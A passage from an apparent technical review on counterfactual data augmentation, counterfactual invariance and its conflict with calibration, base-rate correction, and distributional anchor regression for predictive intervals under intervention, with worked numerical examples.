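The benefit also depended on the model's pretraining. On the other dataset, edited data made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% against 59.7%), but reduced that of RoBERTa, a similar network pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Both networks are old and small by current standards, so minimal edits by crowd workers may help newer models even less.

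### Edits written by language models

Language models can write many more edits than crowd workers, and more varied ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) lets a model rewrite reviews more freely instead of making minimal changes. In some settings, training on these rewrites gave better results than training on human edits. *SALAD* (2025) instead prompts a language model to change only the few words that directly affect the label.

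*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies both kinds of edit to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model writes pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that should affect the score. But an edit may also change the formatting or length, so the method also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them ties. This teaches the reward model not to prefer an answer just because it has bullet points.

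Automatic edits do not always have the intended effect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three language models to edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its prediction. This worked for 73% to 92% of texts in topic classification, but for only 34% to 51% in natural language inference. A failure can be due to the edit or to the classifier, because the rate counts changes in the classifier's prediction. The most prominent error was copying from the original, and a copied text is mislabelled if it is added to the training data with a new label. Training on the edits gave mixed results for both accuracy and robustness.

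Even a fluent edit can differ from the text that would have existed. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, but an editor who replaces "great" with "bad" leaves the length unchanged. *LIBERTy* (2026) compares language models' edits with structural counterfactuals, which are produced by intervening in a known causal model and generating the text again. The models' edits resemble people's edits because both change as few words as possible, but explanations based on the models' edits fail when tested against the structural counterfactuals. The comparison concerns explanations of a model's predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

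Most of the evidence comes from small models. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), research on fine-tuning large language models with counterfactual data has been limited.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that these edits aim for. Let $Z$ be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

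$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z',$$

except in cases of total probability zero. This is a condition on each individual case, and it doesn't mention environments.

Nobody observes the same review with two different genres, so ordinary data can't directly confirm that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead derive an independence condition that every such predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition's form depends on the direction of cause and effect. Below, $\perp$ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

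When the label causes the inputs, the condition is $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Suppose a reviewer chooses a star rating $Y$ and then writes a review to explain it. The part of the review that the genre $Z$ does not affect depends only on the rating and noise, so among reviews with the same rating, the predictions must have the same distribution for every genre.

When the inputs cause the label, the condition is usually $f(X) \perp Z$. Suppose $Y$ is whether readers mark a product review as helpful, and $Z$ is whether its tone is positive. Book reviewers may be more positive, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more readily, which makes the type of product a confounder. The part of the text that tone does not affect is independent of tone. But it is not independent of tone among the reviews marked helpful. A helpful review with a negative tone probably had less generous readers, so it is more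 likely to be well written. Requiring $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ here would be a mistake. (It is the right condition if the link between $Z$ and $Y$ is spurious and comes only from how reviews got into the dataset.)

To train a model towards the right condition, one can penalize differences between the groups' distributions of predictions, either overall or among cases with the same label. Veitch and colleagues tested this on a task where the label caused the inputs, using Amazon reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a hidden signal. When they switched the signal, the model with the matching penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. In another task of this type, with natural reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in tone.

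A predictor can satisfy the independence without being counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a simple example that also works for predictors. Let $Z$ and $U$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let $X$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The predictor $f(X) = X$ gives 1 half the time whether $Z$ is heads or tails, so it satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$. But turning $Z$ over would change every prediction. The paper proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independences limits how often the prediction would change.

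They also show that exact invariance is hard to achieve. When variables are discrete, a counterfactually invariant function can, in almost all causal models, use only inputs that $Z$ does not affect. If $Z$ affects every input, the function's prediction must be constant. Penalties can still make a model less sensitive to $Z$, as in the Amazon experiment, but checking this requires counterfactual test cases. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying crowd workers to edit training data, but recommend edited examples for testing.

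### The conflict with calibration

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to detect a disease on X-rays. The disease causes the appearance of the film, so a model that is counterfactually invariant to the hospital satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, where $Z$ is the hospital. Let the model flag 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both. Half the patients have the disease at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. For every 1,000 patients:

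| Hospital | Sick and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Chance of disease if flagged | Chance of disease if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (base rate 50%) | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| B (base rate 20%) | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% |

No single probability for a flagged patient is right at both hospitals. If the hospitals are equally large, the forecast calibrated on their pooled data is 68%, which is 12 points too low at A and 18 points too high at B.

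Bayes' rule shows that this is not peculiar to the example. For any output $s$ of the model,

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid f=s,\,Z=z)}{P(Y=0\mid f=s,\,Z=z)} = \frac{P(f=s\mid Y=1)}{P(f=s\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=z)}{P(Y=0\mid Z=z)}.$$

Invariance makes the first factor on the right the same at both hospitals (here a flag always multiplies the odds by 4). The second factor, the odds implied by the base rate, differs between them. Calibration at both hospitals would require $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$, meaning that the same output goes with the same chance of disease at each. This is impossible unless the first factor is always zero or infinite, in which case the model never makes a mistake.

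The same conflict is well known in fairness research, where $Z$ is an attribute such as race. There, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is called *separation* (not the Brier score term) and $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$ is called *sufficiency*. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes several versions of the result, including those of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ, only a perfect score can satisfy both conditions.

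If the inputs cause the label and the invariance condition is $f(X) \perp Z$, both groups must have the same average forecast. But forecasts calibrated in each group must average to that group's base rate, so not even a perfect model can satisfy both conditions when the base rates differ.

Counterfactual invariance can still protect calibration on the pooled data. Veitch and colleagues consider new populations with the same causal structure and the same overall rate of the outcome, but a different association between $Z$ and $Y$. They show that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor in training is also the best one in the new population. When the label causes the inputs, the predictor's pooled calibration carries over too. If hospital A had the 20% base rate and hospital B had the 50% rate, flagged patients would still have a 68% chance of disease overall. If the overall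 base rate changed, the 68% forecast would be wrong.

Researchers disagree about which property to give up. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) argues that separation is an unhelpful criterion and favours calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) keeps sufficiency and comes as close to separation as possible. When the aim is accurate probabilities, one can also keep the invariant model and convert its output separately for each hospital.

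### Correcting for the base rate

The conversion uses the standard prior correction. If a model states the probability $p$ after training on data with base rate $\pi$, and the base rate where people use it is $\pi'$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi' = 0.2$, a stated probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.83. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks cases, so it has no effect on AUROC.

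The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the model is calibrated on its training data and the inputs have the same distribution in both places among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. Applying it also requires the new base rate $\pi'$, which we can estimate from unlabelled cases under the same assumption about the inputs. In the X-ray example, the share of flagged patients is $0.8\pi' + 0.2(1-\pi')$, so if 32% of a hospital's patients are flagged, its base rate is 20%.

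If the correction uses only the model's output, it is valid for each hospital if the output's distribution given the outcome is the same at both. This is the invariance condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. However, the corrected forecasts depend on the hospital, so they are no longer invariant.

Balanced training sets need this correction even when there is only one group. Kaushik and colleagues chose equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and flipping every label kept the numbers equal. If only 20% of the reviews people later give the model are negative, its predicted probabilities of a negative review will be too high.

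The correction is right for a training set balanced by random sampling within each class, but not in general for edited data, because a negative review made by editing a positive one is not a typical negative review. In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the example with two genres, label-flipping edits bring the share of negative reviews to 50% in each. If a review's text gives no hint of the reviewer's opinion, a model calibrated on the edited data assigns it a 50% chance of being negative. Correcting for the original overall rate of 55% raises this to 55%. In the original data the chance is 80% for a horror film and 30% for a romance, so the corrected forecast is wrong for both. Using each genre's base rate would fix this case but would also restore the dependence on genre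 that the edits removed.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal these errors, and few studies seem to have measured calibration directly after such training. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, measured something close to it. They trained a question-answering model on a standard dataset plus tens of thousands of variations of its questions and answers, generated by language models. They then fitted a second, simpler model on 500 cases to predict from the first model's confidence whether its answer was correct. On datasets unlike the training data, these predictions were about 5% more accurate on average than those for a model trained without the variations, and up to 11% more accurate on one dataset.

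This suggests that the model's confidence became more informative, but part of the gain may come from the larger training set, since the comparison model received no extra data. The test also measures a second model's prediction of whether an answer is right, not the probabilities that a classifier gives to its classes. It therefore does not show whether training on edited examples improves or worsens those probabilities when the base rate changes.

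## Why can an invariant predictor be miscalibrated?

Invariance requires a predictor to behave consistently across environments, but it does not require forecasts to match outcomes, as calibration does. An invariant predictor may make the same errors in every environment, fit the causal inputs imperfectly, or have a constant loss for reasons unrelated to accurate probabilities. Its invariance also may not hold outside the training environments.

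### The same error in every environment

Suppose a model assigns a 90% risk to some patients, and 80% of them fall ill at each hospital. The model is an invariant predictor in the sense of Wald and colleagues, but its forecast for these patients is ten percentage points too high at every hospital.

Anyone with outcomes from one hospital can fix this by replacing 90% with 80%, and the same correction works at the other hospitals. Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues generalizes this. If a predictor $f$ is invariant across the training environments, a single function $g$ makes $g(f(X))$ calibrated in all of them, with mean squared error in each no larger than that of $f$. Conversely, a predictor that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them.

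The proof starts with one environment $e$. Of all the functions that one could apply to the output of $f$, the one with the lowest mean squared error returns the average outcome at each output:

$$g_e(a) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=a,\ E=e].$$

$g_e$ cannot do worse than leaving the forecasts unchanged, because that is one of the options. It also calibrates the forecasts, because the cases that now get the value $b$ have outcomes that average $b$. Invariance means that $g_e(a)$ is the same in every environment where the output $a$ occurs, so one function $g$ works for all of them. Conversely, a predictor that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, because the average outcome at output $a$ is $a$ in each environment where $a$ occurs. In the example, the correction lowers the Brier score for the affected patients from 0.17 to 0.16.

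Fairness research has a close counterpart, with groups of people in place of environments. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, if a score satisfies sufficiency, relabeling its values makes it calibrated in every group.

Ordinary training can produce this kind of shared error. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) explains that when every training example has a definite label, the log loss approaches its minimum only as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the outputs towards 0 and 1 even after the network classifies every example correctly, which makes it overconfident. Suppose this makes all the network's log-odds 1.6 times their true values. The network then outputs 0.90 where the true probability is 0.80, and 0.99 where it is 0.95. Each output still corresponds to exactly one true probability, so the network is invariant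 under any covariate shift, and dividing its log-odds by 1.6 calibrates it.

Accuracy does not reveal such errors, because the correction never changes which class gets the higher probability. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) point out in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that a classifier can have the highest possible accuracy even if it always gives the more likely class a probability of 1.

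Yoshida and Naganuma also note that a model can be equally overconfident in every environment and still be invariant, but their formula describes the opposite error. For a model that is overconfident by 0.1, they write

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha] = \min(1,\ \alpha+0.1).$$

Under this formula, events forecast at 80% happen 90% of the time, so the model is underconfident. The formula for overconfidence would be $\max(0,\ \alpha-0.1)$. The argument still holds because either curve can be the same in every environment. But someone who used the printed formula to correct an overconfident model would raise forecasts that are already too high.

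They also report that networks whose calibration was consistent across environments were mostly well calibrated, and conclude that the two properties are empirically equivalent. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because they judge invariance by whether the expected calibration error (ECE) is similar in each environment. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals get a disease risk forecast of 0.9 and half get 0.6. At the first hospital, the 0.9 forecast is 20 points too high and the 0.6 forecast is right. At the second, the 0.9 forecast is right and the 0.6 forecast is 20 points too high. The ECE is 0.10 at both, but neither forecast corresponds to the same disease rate at the two hospitals. An invariant model can also have unequal ECEs. If 0.9 is ten points too high everywhere and 0.6 is always right, the ECE is 0.05 where half the patients get 0.9 and 0.09 where nine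 tenths do.

The correction in Lemma 1 cannot make a useless model useful. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes a model that makes random predictions as satisfying the invariance condition in every environment. That is true only if the outcome is equally common in all of them, because the outcome occurs at the base rate whatever the model predicts. If the base rate is 30% everywhere, Lemma 1 replaces every random prediction with 0.3.

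### Causal inputs with an imperfect fit

Suppose heavy smokers have a 90% risk of some lung condition and light smokers a 50% risk, and smoking is the only causal parent. A model gives both types a risk of 70%. If half the patients are heavy smokers, 70% of the patients do fall ill, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Then a campaign persuades people to smoke less, and the share of heavy smokers falls to 10%. The rate of disease is now

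$$0.1\times0.9 + 0.9\times0.5 = 0.54,$$

and the forecast is 16 points too high. The campaign changed only how much people smoke, so smoking is still an invariant set.

The model uses the right input but is not an invariant predictor, so Lemma 1 doesn't apply. No single replacement for 0.7 is right both before and after the campaign.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true risk of a patient with inputs $x$. Under covariate shift, which leaves $\eta$ unchanged, the rate of disease among patients with score $s$ in environment $e$ is

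$$P_e(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s) = \mathbb{E}_e[\eta(X) \mid f(X)=s].$$

The outcome rate among patients with a given score stays the same if and only if their average true risk does. The overall mix of patients can still change a great deal. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the average of an input $X$ moves from −0.5 to 0.5, but the score and the true risk both depend only on how far $X$ is from zero, so patients with the same score always have the same true risk. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a risk of 0.5 both before and after the shift, so the calibration error is large and the shift does not change it.

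They turn the condition into a training penalty that uses unlabelled cases from the new environment. The penalty requires an estimate of $\eta$, which comes from a second output of the same network, trained on the old data. If this output also gave heavy and light smokers the same risk, the penalty would be zero despite the problem.

One can also require multicalibration, which means that the forecasts are right on average for many overlapping groups or weightings of the patients. Let $h(x) \geq 0$ be a weight. If the model's weighted error $\mathbb{E}[h(X)(Y-f(X))]$ is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value on the old population, then its average error in a population reweighted by $h$ is at most $\alpha/\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for forecasts of quantiles. The 70% forecast would fail such a test, because its weighted error is −0.10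 when $h$ is 1 for light smokers and 0 for heavy ones.

This guarantee covers only shifts that correspond to a weight in the chosen class, and it is weak for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the average error in a group that makes up 5% of the old population could be up to 20 percentage points. But the guarantee does not require the exact risk at every input.

Fitting errors matter more when someone can choose the intervention after seeing the model. Kühne and colleagues simulated a prediction-intervention game in which a follower intervened either to increase the model's error or to lower its predictions. When they fitted the models to a finite sample from a nonlinear system, the follower could move cases to regions where the fitted function differed from the true conditional average. The error of models that used only the parents or the stable blanket therefore varied somewhat with intervention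 strength, but less so as the training sample grew. They measured squared error, not calibration, but moving cases to where the fit is poor can worsen both.

### A constant loss

A forecast of 0.5 for everyone has a constant Brier score, as shown earlier. At a base rate of $q$, the score splits into two parts:

$$(0.5-q)^2 + q(1-q) = 0.25.$$

The first term is the miscalibration and the second is the variance of the outcome. At a base rate of 70% they are 0.04 and 0.21, and at 20% they are 0.09 and 0.16. Any increase in miscalibration exactly offsets the fall in variance, so the score stays the same.

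A method designed to keep risk constant can select this forecast over others. The table compares three models for the smokers, before and after the campaign.

| Forecast for heavy and light smokers | Brier score, 50% heavy | Brier score, 10% heavy | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (the true risks) | 0.170 | 0.234 | in both populations |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.274 | only before the campaign |
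| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | in neither |

If both populations were training environments, V-REx with a very large penalty would choose the last model. The score stays the same when the mix changes only if the average loss is equal for both types of smoker. Light smokers have a 50% risk, so their average loss cannot be lower than 0.25. The model can only equalize the losses by making worse forecasts for heavy smokers, and a forecast of 0.5 raises their loss to exactly 0.25.

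Even if a model predicts each patient's true risk $p$, its average loss changes with the mix of patients, because a yes-or-no outcome has variance $p(1-p)$ and so is harder to predict for some patients than for others. Neither a worse Brier score in a new hospital nor a stable one is therefore enough to tell whether the model is still calibrated.

### Invariance that does not extend to new environments

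Suppose three hospitals share a team of technicians, who mark 80% of the films from sick patients and 20% of those from healthy ones. Half the patients at each hospital are sick. A model that predicts an 80% risk for marked films and a 20% risk for unmarked ones is calibrated at all three. At a fourth hospital, where half the patients are also sick, different technicians mark every film. The model predicts an 80% risk for every patient there, 30 points above the actual rate of 50%.

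As Kühne and colleagues note, even unlimited data from the first three hospitals would not rule this out. Calibration in several environments does guarantee calibration in any mixture of them, according to Wald and colleagues, because the outcomes at a given forecast average to that forecast in each part of the mixture. The fourth hospital is not a mixture of the others. (Under extra assumptions, calibration across enough varied environments does rule out features like the marks.)

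A formal test of invariance has the same limit. The method in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) reweights a single dataset according to a model's predictions to create artificial environments. If the noise is independent of the causal prediction, the mean squared error of the causal function should be the same in all of them. The paper warns that its test checks only this invariance. The further condition that identifies the causal function cannot be tested in general, so other functions can also pass. If the model class does not contain the causal function, the method instead looks for the best invariant function in the class.

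### When invariance does give calibration

A defender of causal methods can reply that these examples involve flawed models or the wrong inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $S$ be an invariant set, and let the model state the exact probability $\eta_S(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X_S=x)$. In any environment $e$ that preserves this conditional probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \eta_S(X_S)=a] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\eta_S(X_S) \mid \eta_S(X_S)=a\big] = a.$$

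The first step replaces each outcome by its average given the inputs, which is $\eta_S(X_S)$ in every such environment. The model is therefore calibrated under every intervention that preserves the conditional, including interventions that change the distribution of the inputs completely. (A continuous outcome needs more, because its average does not determine its distribution.)

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that medical researchers can use this result to decide which changes in a model's performance to expect. Prognosis often predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, so a different mix of patients changes AUROC but should leave calibration intact. Diagnosis usually predicts a cause from its effects, so a change in how common the disease is leaves AUROC intact but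 breaks calibration, which is the base-rate conflict described above. Van Amsterdam therefore considers it a good sign if one measure changes and the other stays stable. If neither changes, the hospitals being compared may be too similar for a real test.

The theorem behind the prognosis half does not hold for calibration as van Amsterdam defines it. His definition of perfect calibration, like the one used here, concerns the average outcome at each predicted probability, but his proof makes the stronger assumption that the model predicts the true risk at every value of the inputs. The model that gave all smokers a risk of 70% is a counterexample, because it meets the definition before the campaign but not afterwards.

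Moskvichev and Sejdinovic describe a scale between the two requirements. At one end, forecasts match outcomes on average over everyone. In the middle, they match within each of several groups. At the other end, called individual calibration, they match at every input. Only individual calibration protects against every possible change in the mix of inputs.

Van Amsterdam found some evidence for the pattern in AUROC by reanalysing 1,170 validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data contained no numerical measure of calibration, so the reanalysis did not test the claim that calibration is more stable for prognostic models.

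For the reply to hold exactly, a model with an invariant set of inputs must meet four conditions:

- Its form must be able to represent the true risk at every input.
- There must be enough data to estimate that risk. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) notes that perfect calibration may require infinitely many samples if the score comes from data.
- The inputs must stay within the range that the training data cover. Different environments can cover different parts of it.
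- The intervention must leave the mechanism that produces the outcome unchanged.

Reweighting can help check the first condition. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that when the true relationship is not a straight line, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the risk is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for people who smoke zero, one and two packs a day. The best line has a slope of 0.40 if the three groups are equally large, but 0.29 if two-pack smokers are a tenth of the population and the others are split evenly. If the true relationship were a straight line, the slope would be the same in both cases. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) therefore recommends refitting the model with more weight on different parts of the data and checking whether the coefficients change. Stable coefficients are only weak evidence that the model has the right form, since a small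 sample can hide a change and the chosen weights can miss some kinds of error.

The fourth condition often fails gradually. According to *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026), mechanisms that are otherwise stable may vary slightly because of measurement error, effects missing from the model or slow changes in the system. The paper's method splits the outcome's conditional distribution into a part that is the same everywhere and a part that varies. Its guarantees still require the first part to be exactly invariant, and it leaves approximate invariance to future work.

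Small violations cause only limited calibration error. Suppose the model was within $\delta_1$ of the true risk at every input, and the true risk has since changed by at most $\delta_2$ at any input. Then, among patients with a given forecast, the forecast differs from the average risk by at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$, whatever the mix of patients. The 70% forecast for smokers was wrong by 20 points for each type, so its calibration error cannot exceed 20 points unless the risks change. If better treatment lowered every patient's risk by two points, a model that had been exact would be off by two points.

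### Why neural networks seldom meet these conditions

The bound requires the error to be small at every input, and a low average error does not ensure this. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for every patient, but 1% of patients have a 90% risk and the rest have about 9%. The model's average error is below two percentage points, and it is calibrated on this population, so a calibration test on held-out data from the same population would find no problem. If an intervention makes the high-risk patients half the population, about half of all patients will fall ill, but the model will still predict 10%.

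Researchers can rarely measure a network's error at every input. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so a million patients would provide only about one case for each. A network must generalize from similar cases, and the training data do not determine how it does this. Lopez-Paz hypothesizes that networks trained to zero error learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and memorize the exceptions. If so, a network's forecasts for members of a minority in the training data would look perfect, but it would give new members the forecast that suits the majority. An intervention can expose this kind of error.

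It is also hard to check whether an image is within the range of the training data, because every pixel can lie within the usual limits even when the image shows a combination that never occurred in training. A network that works from pixels also has to learn invariant features, because the pixels themselves are not an invariant set of inputs. The approximate versions of IRM learn such features unreliably.

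Recalibration on the old data corrects only some of these errors. Dividing all log-odds by 1.6 removes overconfidence that is the same for everyone. But any correction based only on the network's output must give patients with the same forecast the same corrected forecast, so it cannot separate heavy smokers from light ones if the network gives both a risk of 70%.

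## Can a whole predictive distribution stay valid under intervention?

For a continuous outcome such as tumour extent, a forecast of the average is often not enough. A surgeon may need an interval that contains the true extent in 90% of cases, or a full probability distribution that yields an interval at any coverage level. The outcome's causal equation determines such a distribution, and intervals from that distribution keep their coverage under any intervention on the inputs. But the model must get the spread right as well as the average, and methods that try to learn both have guarantees only under strong assumptions.

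### Intervals after a change in cigarette prices

In the linear system from anchor regression, smoking is $X := A + H$ and tumour extent is $Y := X + H$, where $A$ stands for cheap cigarettes and $H$ for dust. Predicting $Y$ with $bX$ gives the error $(1-b)A + (2-b)H$. Suppose an analyst fits 90% intervals while the variance $s^2$ of $A$ is 1. The errors are normal, so each interval extends 1.64 standard deviations of the error on either side of the prediction. The table gives the intervals' coverage when cigarette prices vary more, which raises $s^2$.

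| Rule | 90% interval | Coverage at $s^2=1$ | Coverage at $s^2=4$ | Coverage at $s^2=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least squares | $1.5X \pm 1.16$ | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| anchor regression, $\gamma=4$ | $1.2X \pm 1.36$ | 90% | 87% | 71% |
| causal | $X \pm 1.64$ | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Least squares has the shortest interval and loses the most coverage. If prices stopped varying, its intervals would be too wide and would contain 98% of tumours. With anchor regression, the bound on squared error holds up to $s^2 = 4$, but coverage still falls to 87% at $s^2 = 4$ because the analyst set the interval width using the smaller error at $s^2 = 1$.

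The causal rule's error is $H$ itself, and cigarette prices do not affect dust. More generally, if $Y := g(X) + U_Y$, an interval around $g(X)$ contains the outcome exactly when $U_Y$ lies between two fixed limits. An intervention on $X$ cannot change how often that happens, even if the new value of $X$ depends on the hidden confounder or the noise is not normal.

The endpoints of the causal interval are also robust quantile forecasts. The upper endpoint forecasts the 95% quantile, and the usual loss for such a forecast is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above it and 0.05 per unit when the outcome is below. Henzi and colleagues prove that, with additive noise, only the causal function plus the noise's quantile has both a constant quantile loss across interventions on the inputs and the lowest worst-case loss over them. In the example, the upper endpoint's expected loss is 0.10 for every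 $s^2$. The expected loss of the least-squares upper endpoint is 0.07 at $s^2=1$ and 0.60 at $s^2=25$.

All of this depends on the noise distribution staying the same. If jobs become dustier and the variance of $H$ rises from 1 to 4, the causal interval covers only 59% of tumours, while the least-squares interval covers 70%. Such changes are common in medicine. Henzi and colleagues cite forecasts of the length of intensive care stays that became less accurate as treatments and hospital organization changed.

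### Right on average or right at every input

The causal rule's 90% coverage is an average over all patients. In the training data, patients who smoke more also tend to have dustier jobs. At smoking level $x$, the dust $H$ has mean $x/2$ and variance $1/2$. The interval $x \pm 1.64$ does not account for this, so it is too wide for average smokers and too low for heavy ones. The table compares the training patients who happen to smoke $x$ with a population in which someone sets smoking to $x$ for everyone.

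| Interval | Patients | Coverage at $x=0$ | Coverage at $x=2$ | Coverage at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal, $x \pm 1.64$ | happen to smoke $x$ | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| causal, $x \pm 1.64$ | under do($X=x$) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| least squares, $1.5x \pm 1.16$ | happen to smoke $x$ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| least squares, $1.5x \pm 1.16$ | under do($X=x$) | 76% | 55% | 36% |

Under do($X=3$) everyone smokes 3 units whatever their job, so smoking carries no information about dust. Tumour extent is then normal with mean 3 and variance 1, which is the distribution the causal interval describes. The least-squares interval describes tumour extent among people who chose to smoke 3 units, and it is exact for them until prices change.

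Real changes often fall between these two cases. At $s^2 = 25$ people still choose how much to smoke, but prices explain most of the differences between them. Smoking is then a weak predictor of dust, and the causal interval covers about 90% of tumours even among patients who happen to smoke 3 units. If there were no hidden confounder, the causal interval would have the right coverage at every $x$ in both kinds of population.

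### Anchor regression for distributions

The anchor regression interval in the first table had too little coverage because its width came from the training conditions. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, fit the centre and the spread together under the same kind of penalty. They describe the outcome with a *transformation model*,

$$P(Y \le y \mid X = x) = F\big(h(y) - x^\top\beta\big),$$

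where $F$ is a fixed distribution function, such as the standard normal one, and $h$ is an increasing function that the method learns from the data. If $h$ is a straight line and $F$ is normal, this is ordinary linear regression with normal errors. A curved $h$ allows skewed outcomes such as house prices. The method also handles ordered categories and censored outcomes, for which the data contain only a bound.

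The penalty needs a substitute for the prediction error. Kook and colleagues use the *score residual* $r$, which measures how fast a case's log-likelihood would change if one shifted $h$ by a small constant. In the normal linear model it is the prediction error divided by its standard deviation. They then minimize

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\text{-likelihood}_i \;+\; \frac{\xi}{n}\,\lVert P_A r\rVert^2,$$

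where $P_A$ has the same meaning as in anchor regression and $\xi$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the normal linear model, this gives the same coefficients as anchor regression with $\gamma = 1 + 2\xi$. Minimizing over the variance as well makes the fitted variance equal to the whole anchor regression objective, which is the worst-case mean squared error over the permitted shifts. With $\xi = 1.5$, the forecast in the smoking example is normal with mean $1.2x$ and variance 0.80, and the 90% interval is $1.2x \pm 1.47$. This interval covers 93% of tumours at $s^2=1$, 90% at $s^2=4$ and 75% at $s^2=25$. So if cigarette prices never vary more than $s^2 = 4$, the analyst gets at least 90% coverage from an interval shorter than the causal one.

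That calculation relies on normal errors. If the errors can have any distribution, the bound of 0.80 guarantees 90% coverage only if the interval extends 2.83 on either side (since $0.1 \times 2.83^2 = 0.80$), which is much wider than the causal interval.

Outside the normal linear model, the theoretical guarantee is weaker. Kook and colleagues prove that, as $\xi$ goes to infinity, the average score residual stays the same under every intervention do($A=a$) if that average depends linearly on the anchors. This condition holds automatically when the anchors are labels such as hospitals. They point out that the result does not apply to the residuals' higher moments, such as their variance. Coverage depends on those moments. If the residuals average zero at two hospitals but have a standard deviation of 1 at the first and 1.5 at the second, a normal interval that covers 90% of cases at the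 first hospital covers 73% at the second.

As the penalty grows, the fitted distribution also does not, in general, converge to the causal distribution. In one simulation, the estimated effect was still biased under a strong penalty even though the anchor was a valid instrument. An analyst therefore can't use the causal coverage result to justify the intervals.

The method improved some difficult forecasts. Kook and colleagues predicted median house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, using the town as the anchor. They tested on each town after fitting on the other 91. A mild penalty improved the log score in the three hardest places to predict (Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End), but made it worse for most other towns. For Beacon Hill, the penalized models gave flatter distributions, with more probability on prices above $50,000. The data cap prices at that amount, and all three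 Beacon Hill tracts were at the cap. A wider forecast was clearly better there, but three tracts are too few to tell whether its width was right.

In simulations, the benefit of the penalty depended on whether the shift was new. In one set of training data, the anchor was always $-1$ or $1$. A strong penalty helped when the anchor was set to 3 in the test data and had a weak effect on the input. The penalty was harmful when the anchor was set to 1, a value already present in training, and its effect was strong. The paper evaluates all these forecasts by log score, which mixes errors in the centre and the spread, so it offers no direct evidence on coverage.

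### When the spread depends on the inputs

Additive noise implies that tumours vary equally at every level of smoking. Henzi and colleagues drop this assumption and use a *location-scale model*,

$$Y := \mu(X) + \sigma(X)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ gives the centre, $\sigma$ gives the spread, and a hidden confounder may link the noise $\varepsilon$ to $X$. Their target is the *interventional distribution*, which is the distribution of $Y$ under do($X=x$) for each $x$.

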